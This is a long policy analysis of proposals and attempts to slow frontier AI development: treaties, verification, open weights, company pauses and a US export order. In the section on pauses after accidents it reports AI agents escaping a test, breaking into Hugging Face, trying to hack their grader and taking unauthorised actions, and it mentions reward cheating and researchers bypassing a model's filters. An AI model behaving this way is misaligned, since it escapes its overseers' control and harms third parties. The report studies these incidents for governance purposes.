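A member that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, due within five days. The council could then order more monitoring, make the accused country give up hardware or call for sanctions. Scher and colleagues expect that trade sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council would normally come before any use of force.

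As a last resort, members could sabotage a project through a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its data centres. They could do this to members and non-members. The attacking country would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but non-members would have made no such promise.

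Countries outside the agreement would mostly face trade restrictions, which would build on existing US export controls on advanced chips. By default, members would refuse to sell these countries AI chips or chipmaking machines. Companies there could still rent chips located in member countries, where inspectors could see how the chips were used.

Scher and colleagues cite attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents for using force. The United States and Israel reportedly carried out the Stuxnet cyberattack, and both countries launched air strikes in June 2025. These attacks suggest that a strong coalition could act against a small country's AI project. They offer little evidence about what would happen if the United States or China cheated, since both have nuclear weapons and each could veto the council's decisions. Enforcement between those two would depend mainly on each country's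 fear that the other would resume the race, as in Gan's model.

Scher and colleagues suggest phasing all this in. The two countries would begin with a joint declaration and some sharing of information. They would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other before large training runs. They would bring the full limits into force only after testing the verification methods together. Early monitoring would give the countries practice, but frontier development would continue in the meantime.

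### What inspectors could do now

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed the tools for checking an agreement. They reviewed earlier work, talked to experts and roughly estimated how long each tool would take to develop. They assumed that governments might spend billions of dollars on cheating. Most of the tools still need years of work, but Scher and Thiergart think countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they needed to start very soon, because inspectors inside data centres can often substitute for the missing technology.

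Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combined a literature review with 18 expert interviews. They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could eventually provide separate evidence that a country was complying:

- security features built into AI chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things like power use, to check that a data centre's reported work accounts for all its activity;
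- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

The last three could start soonest because they need little new technology. The first three have weaknesses that a determined government could probably exploit until engineers improve them. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but nobody has yet built or tested many of them. They studied only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their cautious optimism doesn't apply to the much smaller clusters that the draft by Scher and colleagues would regulate.

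The table combines the findings of the two surveys.

| Measure | Time needed | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Register of chips, with inspections of declared data centres | Less than a year | Undeclared chips stay off the register |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work | Little preparation | Depends on who knows about a violation and will reveal it |
| Slower connections between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing equipment | Inspectors need access to the site |
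| Sealed monitoring devices for existing chips | One to two years, plus about a year to make and fit them | Governments must find the chips first |
| Secure location reporting built into new chips | At least two years, plus more than a year to replace most old chips | Must withstand attacks by governments |

Inspectors could, for example, limit connection speeds between groups of chips without seeing a company's code. A group of 128 chips might be able to exchange data quickly within the group but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. The chips could still run a model and send its answers to customers, since text requires little data. They could not efficiently take part in a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange much larger amounts of data.

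The studies all conclude that verification would at first have to rely mostly on people and inspections. This consensus is weaker evidence than it seems, because Scher helped write the draft agreement and one of the surveys, and was the sole author of the paper on research restrictions. Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute RAND, provide a more independent view. Even a system that worked would have to meet the condition in Gan's model that neither country loses more from monitoring than it gains from the pause.

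### How a pause would end

Scher and colleagues set no end date for the restrictions. They suggest governments might lift them once alignment researchers have had years of success and agree on which methods work. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a closely monitored international project to develop AI. A country could leave earlier with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still use force against it.

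*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how arms-control and environmental treaties end, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. None defines the success that would make the treaty unnecessary, and they mostly describe how an unhappy member can leave. The United States used a withdrawal clause in 2002 to leave the treaty limiting missile defences, and North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although many countries don't recognise its withdrawal.

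Finke compares possible conditions for raising a ceiling on training compute. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe to develop. Members could instead wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause one. Accidents with today's models are also weak evidence about stronger ones. Progress in safety research is the most accurate guide, but experts would have to agree on what counts as enough. Finke mentions several possible tests, such as whether well-paid testers can get a model to produce harmful output.

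Finke would leave the conditions for resuming development to be decided later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose them. If members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a non-member bought enough chips to catch up, members would have time to restart development before it finished building.

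Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could keep the pause going by refusing to lift it, whereas under Finke's, a country could end the pause after five years by rejecting both the new conditions and the extension. Finke mentions letting a chosen group of members decide as a possible remedy. I think countries would be more willing to sign Finke's version because none would risk being stuck in it forever, but it offers less protection if safety research goes slowly.

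Even five years may be too long, since cooperation in Gan's main example stops being worthwhile after about 19 months.

### What happens to published weights

Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models in mid-2025 that had been trained with more compute than their draft agreement allows. Many had public weights, which nobody can withdraw, so the draft lets people keep using these models but limits further training to 10²³ FLOP, about a thirtieth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

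The limit on unmonitored chips would affect the largest open models more than the training rules would. It applies to memory as well as speed, so an unmonitored cluster could have at most 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3's published weights take up 1,560 gigabytes, so anyone who wanted to hold the whole model in the chips' memory would have to run it in a monitored facility, where inspectors might be able to check what it was doing. People could still run smaller open models on their own hardware.

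The draft is lenient about existing models partly because Scher and colleagues didn't think, in August 2025, that those models could contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that if stronger models appeared before an agreement, governments would have to control how people ran models as well as how they trained them. Open models released since then are much stronger, so this part of the draft probably needs rewriting.

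In the 2026 paper, Scher proposes two further defences against models that could do AI research by themselves. Governments would try to prevent companies from developing such models, and would use security rules and limits on publication to keep any that did exist from spreading. They could also restrict monitored chips to approved models. These defences work best before such a model is published, because once one is public, any group with enough unmonitored chips can use it.

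The November 2025 draft doesn't require developers to keep weights private, so new open models would be legal if their developers followed the training rules. The technical body could test new models and stop a training run that showed worrying capabilities. A new model could use at most a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, so at first it would probably be weaker than the best existing open models. Developers would therefore have more reason to improve those older models, up to the limit on further training.

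Other designs focus less on published weights. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above a critical size but would not affect models that have already been trained. Finke assumes that people would probably remain free to use AI systems at least as powerful as today's. Under either approach, free models could continue to take customers from closed ones during a pause.

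### Free release below a ceiling

Some proposals, such as the tiers of openness in *Beyond the Binary*, would keep most models open and restrict only the dangerous ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that banning open models would mainly push their use into places that are harder to govern. It proposes controlling hardware instead, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can find, while weights are files that people can copy instantly.

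An enforced pause could combine these ideas. A government would check the size of a training run before it began and the model's capabilities before its release. It would need both checks because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. Developers could publish the weights of any model below a certain level of capability. Above that level they would have to keep the weights private, and above a higher level they would have to stop development.

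If those two levels were the same, free models would catch up with the best closed ones soon after the pause began, perhaps within about three months if followers kept up the pace of Kimi K3. Closed developers would not be allowed to build anything better, so they would have to compete on price and service. Some might welcome the end of an expensive race. But a breakout would become easier for every country with enough chips.

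The limit for free release would therefore have to be well below the ceiling. It would also need a safety margin, because people can improve a model after downloading it. A generous margin would keep some useful models closed, while a narrow one could allow the release of a model that later proved dangerous. Regulators could loosen a strict limit later, but they couldn't take back a published model.

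### A temporary cut in compute

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, favours speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves. He calls this approach d/acc and revisited it in *d/acc* (2025), a January blog post written a year after he first described it. As part of this approach, he proposed a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years to give people more time to prepare at a critical moment, according to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site.

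Unlike a ceiling on training, this cut would also affect models already published. Everyone would still have the weights, but most would have far fewer chips to run them on. Society could therefore allow open models in normal times and still slow their use in an emergency. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a 90% cut would return the total to its level about 20 months earlier, and a 99% cut to its level about 40 months earlier.

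Developers could still use whatever compute remained for frontier training. If frontier development used a tenth of all AI compute before a 90% cut, developers could continue at full speed by outbidding everyone else for the remaining chips. Hospitals, businesses and people who run open models would then lose access. A 99% cut would leave developers with at most a tenth of the compute they had used before, so a smaller cut would need a limit on training as well.

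One critic quoted by Coinlive called the idea naive because it would need military enforcement, which the critic thought would never happen. Buterin agreed that it would be hard but replied that this is true of almost all proposals for dealing with very powerful AI. The comparison is partly fair, since an agreement like the one by Scher and colleagues could also require force. But that agreement would let people keep using today's AI services. A cut of 90% or more would immediately disrupt many of them, so governments would need much stronger evidence of danger before agreeing to it.

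A worldwide cut would also need some of the same preparation as a longer pause. Scher and colleagues mention hardware locks that would stop new chips from working unless several parties regularly renewed their permission. Locks secure enough to withstand attacks by governments would probably take years to develop and install. Until then, governments would have to cut the power to data centres, so they would need to know where the chips are. Baker and colleagues advise that using any system to shut down chips should require approval from several parties, so that no single government can use it against its rivals.

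Ending the cut would create a compute overhang, because the compute available to developers would rise by a factor of ten to a hundred even if nobody made new chips in the meantime. Governments would have to restore the compute gradually, and a country that expected its rivals to move faster would have a reason to switch its own chips back on early.

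## What happened when AI companies promised restraint

A treaty to stop frontier development would take years to negotiate and would need some monitoring that does not exist yet, while a company can slow down as soon as its managers decide to. Several companies have promised to do so since 2023, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training. But the companies mostly judged for themselves when to stop and resume, and outsiders had few ways to check.

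### The 2023 letter and the promises that followed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most influential AI researchers. They wanted a pause that covered all the important developers and that outsiders could verify, imposed by governments if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading developer agreed to pause. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, a rival to GPT-4, and in July Musk announced his own AI company.

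OpenAI was probably keeping to its own schedule when Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. It had released GPT-4 only a month earlier, and Altman criticised the letter. For a while OpenAI appeared to be complying, but developers often leave gaps between large training runs, and outsiders cannot tell such a gap from a pause.

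Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks a pause "made little sense back then". He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so safety researchers would have learned little from them. Belrose made much the same objection at the time. The argument is good for alignment research but weaker for everything else a pause needs. For example, sealed monitoring devices for AI chips take two or three years to develop and install, and engineers could have started on them in 2023 without waiting for better models.

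Companies kept developing AI but promised to pause if their models became dangerous enough. US Senator Sanders (2026) quoted three of these promises in an August letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow its safety procedures. Meta said in 2025 that "we will stop development" if a model reached a critical level of risk that the company couldn't reduce. OpenAI promised the same year to "halt further development" at a "critical" level of capability until it had strong safeguards.

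Sanders told the companies that this moment had come and asked them to pause, citing new viruses made with AI and models that had escaped their developers' control that summer. These incidents are serious, but they don't establish whether the conditions in the companies' promises had been met. OpenAI and Meta decide for themselves whether a model is "critical" under their own policies, and Anthropic decides whether its safety work is keeping up. If a senator disagrees, neither side can ask a third party to decide.

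### "Pacing the Frontier"

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow down if other developers verifiably did so too. This is how a player in a stag hunt should behave, and Anthropic gives up nothing until another developer slows down.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signers, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and warned that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. According to Axios, they wanted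 the framework to be international.

None of the signers promised to slow anything, so there was no commitment to check. The statement matters more for its signers, who included Amodei, Anthropic's co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed it within hours. In the version of Gan's example where breaking out alone is too dangerous to be worthwhile, a country should pause only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. OpenAI and Anthropic now had public evidence that their main rival's leaders would at least accept a mutual slowdown, but they still had no way to know whether the rival was carrying one out.

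### Pauses after accidents

The first stops followed security failures. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Amodei, they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Anthropic then reported two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by AISI.

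The table lists the stops that the two companies have announced, including a later one at Anthropic that followed no accident.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August | OpenAI | Some training, for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Around 1 September | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Its two incidents |
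| September | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | An internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next generation, for at least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic used the time. Both companies traced the problem partly to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error to earn rewards. Models trained this way can learn to cheat to get the reward. OpenAI added monitoring that alerts its staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and stops the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, and it now cuts off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

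These are useful repairs, but stopping to repair a fault is different from choosing to develop AI more slowly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, called the pauses "a good first step" and asked for predictable, verifiable pacing to replace ad hoc decisions. A commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher hoped that next time the companies would slow down before losing control of something.

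The pauses don't seem to have set developers back much. OpenAI also said in August that it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns, and released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), published six days later, quotes Pachocki as believing that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer".

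METR investigated the Hugging Face incident and agreed to review Anthropic's incident, and the safety group Redwood Research also studied OpenAI's agents. Those reviews can show what went wrong, but checking a pause would require different evidence, such as records of what the companies' chips were doing in August. Both companies paused only some of their training, so outsiders would also need to know how much continued.

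### Amodei's three steps

In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called for companies to slow down even when nothing had gone wrong. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the research that produces better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what badly aligned agents might do with more ability. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

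The essay proposes a ladder of three steps, each of which needs more parties to agree:

- Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

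Anthropic committed to the first step, embedded evaluators, regardless of what others did. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. He concedes in the essay that they are necessary because, although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted by the blogger Brittney Ball in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

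Evaluators don't slow a company down by themselves, so Anthropic had promised only to make itself easier to monitor and had left slowing down for the other two steps. This order makes sense because nobody can rely on a promise to slow down without a way to check it. It also meant that Anthropic gave up little of its lead in September.

Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk, whose company SpaceXAI rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right". *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) also quotes a venture capitalist who accused Amodei of trying to stop open models and concentrate power in Anthropic.

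OpenAI's quick response is some evidence for what Amodei calls the "race to the top". Amodei (2026) explains how this is supposed to work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them. After a few have done so, Amodei says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The effect is strongest if Anthropic is the leading company, but Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

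Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to set an example, and so draws others into both the race to build it and the race to set an example. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) defends the strategy with a rough calculation in which stopping alone looks like a bad bet if things go well 80% of the time when Anthropic gets there first and 60% of the time when someone else does.

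The commenter's numbers leave out Mowshowitz's worry that Anthropic's presence makes every developer hurry. If Anthropic has an even chance of winning, the numbers give a 70% chance of a good outcome if it stays in the race and 60% if it drops out. But if hurrying lowers each developer's chance of a good outcome by more than 10 percentage points, Anthropic would do better to drop out. Nobody has measured that effect. It is smaller if Anthropic's rivals would race just as hard without it, and much of the disagreement between Amodei and Mowshowitz is about whether they would.

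### The November delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large dataset. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its weights, and it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so this is the first of the four stops that a company presented purely as a precaution.

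Anthropic also announced other measures. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, which delayed some launches. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to alignment, security and safeguards. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

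Delaying a model's release does not necessarily slow research. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that in October Amodei defended Anthropic's record by pointing out that it had held Claude Mythos back for four months. The delay cost Anthropic sales and gave the public more time before it faced the model, but a company can keep using an unreleased model to build the next one. Of these measures, only the 14-day wait directly restricts such use.

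Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On OpenRouter, a frontier model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks. At that rate, if Anthropic released its next model six weeks late, its current model would lose roughly 29% of its share during the delay. Six weeks is also about two thirds of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag behind the frontier at its release.

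The model's launch will probably be delayed by less than the start of its training. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei says Anthropic has not paused smaller-scale research, which will let it recover "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Investors did not seem worried either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have moved the price, but executives who feared that shareholders would punish any slowdown now have one counterexample.

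Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues while pretraining is delayed.

The 14-day wait would cause a longer delay. If Anthropic kept it up the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The delays add up because the wait applies to each new model. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. These figures are medians from a forecasting model with wide margins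 of error. The ranking of the measures is more believable than the exact figures, since it mostly depends on whether each measure interrupts the use of AI to improve AI.

Verification was again the weak point. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was about to use its chips for the later stages of training anyway. OpenAI's 2023 gap was ambiguous in the same way. A third commenter replied that someone inside would expose a fake pause, and embedded evaluators could also compare the old training schedule with the computing clusters' records. Amodei says such evaluators have begun work at Anthropic.

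### How fast Anthropic was moving

The fullest outside look at a company's pace, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out between the two essays. It estimates that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and the use of AI.

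The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included other developers' models, growth was only 1.4 times the earlier rate. METR guesses that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up, but is very unsure.

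Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern for anyone who wants to slow the field, since publishing a faster research method would spread it, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement. METR kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on them, which a company's own report would not normally reveal.

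A separate review shows that this access can reveal differences between a company's public and private claims. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document called a speed-up of more than a factor of two "plausible". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in November that it met the threshold.

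### Have the promises failed?

The models METR measured mostly reflected decisions made before the pledges, so its estimate doesn't show that the companies promised to slow down and then sped up. METR compared the twelve months after October 2025 with an earlier period, and its staff finished their visit less than seven weeks after Amodei's September essay appeared. Anthropic announced its November measures after METR had published.

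At the estimated 1.9 times its old rate, Anthropic would have to stop completely for about 25 weeks a year to bring its average back to the old pace. A complete stop of six weeks would only reduce the rate to about 1.7, and Anthropic has stopped much less than that. It is more accurate to criticize the pledges so far as too small to matter much than as broken.

The older, conditional promises have a worse record. They were meant to make companies stop before a danger became serious, but OpenAI and Anthropic announced their first pauses only after their models had got out of control. This does not prove that either company broke its promise, because the promises depended on thresholds that the companies interpreted themselves. The disagreement over Anthropic's threshold suggests that even a company that takes its policy seriously can be slow to conclude that it has reached its limit.

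An evaluator could compare the date each new model finished training with the date Anthropic's staff first used it for capabilities research. If the gap was always at least 14 days, Anthropic kept its promise. The evaluator could then ask whether researchers lost time during the wait or simply used the previous model for the same work. Measuring Anthropic's overall speed again in mid-2027 would be less informative. It would not settle whether the pledges slowed the company, because nobody would know how fast it would have gone without them.

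The day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest gains in its Gemini models. Letting evaluators in would be a start, but Anthropic's example can slow frontier development only if companies like Google also show restraint in the research that improves their models.

### The recombinant DNA pause

Scientists have voluntarily halted promising research before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. One could give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other linked DNA from animal viruses, including tumour-causing viruses, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

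As far as anyone knows, university researchers kept to the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could restart under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Some experiments would need weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976.

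Nobody inspected the laboratories, but a biologist who cheated had little to gain, because earning credit for an experiment meant publishing it and revealing the violation. An AI developer can train a model, use it to improve the next one and profit from the result without revealing that it trained the first. The NIH also funded much of the American research, so it could later make its guidelines a condition of funding, whereas frontier AI is funded by private investors who expect a return.

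Recombinant DNA had hardly any commercial value yet. Herbert Boyer, who signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, more than a year after Asilomar. In *Nature* in 2008, Berg advised scientists in public institutions to work out rules with the public early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. By this standard, it became too late for an Asilomar-style agreement on AI several years ago.

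The biologists also agreed to stop two kinds of experiment while continuing other work, and they agreed on a way to contain most of the risk, using weakened bacteria and better laboratories. AI researchers have no equally accepted way to make a more capable model safe, and "advancing the frontier" covers most of what a leading company does. Anthropic's 14-day wait comes closest to the Berg letter because it restricts only one specific activity.

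AI is easier to police in one respect, because a frontier training run needs a large data centre, while a biologist could do a forbidden experiment on an ordinary laboratory bench. But the 1974 pause also shows the limits of a norm among people who publish their work. The letter did not stop the Soviet Union from building up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering, in the same decade.

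### What would make voluntary restraint hold

Companies could start by promising things that an outsider can check. A cluster's records would easily show whether a company had kept a promise to start pretraining no earlier than January, but a promise to wait until alignment is good enough requires a judgement that the company should not make alone. Evaluators could state publicly whether the company had met its own standard, even if the evidence stayed secret. Anthropic would then keep its right to redact research secrets, but it could no longer decide alone that a threshold was still some way off.

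The promises also have to be mutual. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a five-step scheme. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model fails pauses some of its work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They then study the danger, put safeguards in place, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. If the industry had used this scheme in July, the Hugging Face incident could have stopped similar work at Anthropic, Google and Meta as well as at OpenAI, and OpenAI would have lost less ground by admitting what had happened.

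Competition law makes voluntary restraint harder to coordinate. Rivals that agree to delay their products can look like a cartel, whatever their reasons, and Alaga and Schuett treat this as one of the main obstacles. Amodei makes a similar point about the second step of the September plan, and Anthropic has called for a "lawful" mechanism for pacing. In one version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, developers would use the same outside auditor, and each would agree to pause if any of their models failed. This might reduce the legal risk, but companies would probably still want a government's assurance before relying on it.

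Companies also need to face consequences for breaking a promise. Without legal penalties, those consequences have to come from employees, customers and investors. Employees are probably the strongest group, because a frontier company depends on a few hundred people whom its rivals would gladly hire. More than 1,200 employees have already signed a statement in favour of pacing AI development. If the researchers among them said in advance that they would resign or speak publicly when evaluators reported a violation, a chief executive would have to take that into account. The threat will weaken as AI takes over more of their work.

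Finally, the companies that slow down must not lose so much ground that they abandon the effort. Even if every American developer joined, they would still have to watch developers elsewhere, including Moonshot and other publishers of open weights. By Raschka's measure, the best open model was about three months behind in early December. In Gan's model, a developer with that lead could pause for about six months before a follower that had relied mainly on copying caught up. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, which by the same reckoning would allow a pause of one to two years. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown. If so, even if every American company kept its promise, the slowdown would end too soon unless Chinese developers made a similar promise.

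## What happened when governments used their powers

A company can legally break a promise to slow down, but a government can force it to. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department put two of the world's most capable models out of use with a single letter. Commerce wasn't trying to slow AI development, and neither were most other officials who have restricted the industry, so their measures are better evidence of what a government can stop than of how a deliberate pause would go.

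### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters to block help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to a small group of partners for cyber defence.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable or Mythos. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

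The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, said this amounted to making a cyber weapon operable. He also claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

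Anthropic called the bypass narrow. It later reported that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was defending its own product, so its results deserve some caution. If they are right, the order took little away from attackers, who could use another model.

The two sides settled the dispute by negotiation. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June, Commerce let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The terms, which Tech Policy Press quotes, also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the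 next day, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Commerce can reimpose the controls if the company fails to do so (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, without being ordered to.

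The withdrawal stopped people using the models, but it didn't stop Anthropic training new ones. Research probably suffered most from the two weeks when foreign employees had no access. Rozenshtein points out that such a ban could shut out some of the people needed to fix the fault.

Anthropic also lost selling time. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been available to customers for about 18 of the 37 days since its release. If free equivalents take as long to arrive as K3 did, 95 days, a 19-day withdrawal removes a fifth of the time a closed model has without a free rival. Frequent orders like this could discourage investment in much the same way as fast copying. This single order did not discourage investment, since Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the following quarter.

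### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to send Anthropic an "is informed" letter. Such a letter privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, and it takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce regularly uses these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Commerce had never before applied one to every foreigner in the world.

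Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* shows that the order's legal basis was doubtful. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered all foreigners. Under the export regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". Someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never sees the weights. The Commerce Department itself has treated cloud computing as a service outside the controls, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

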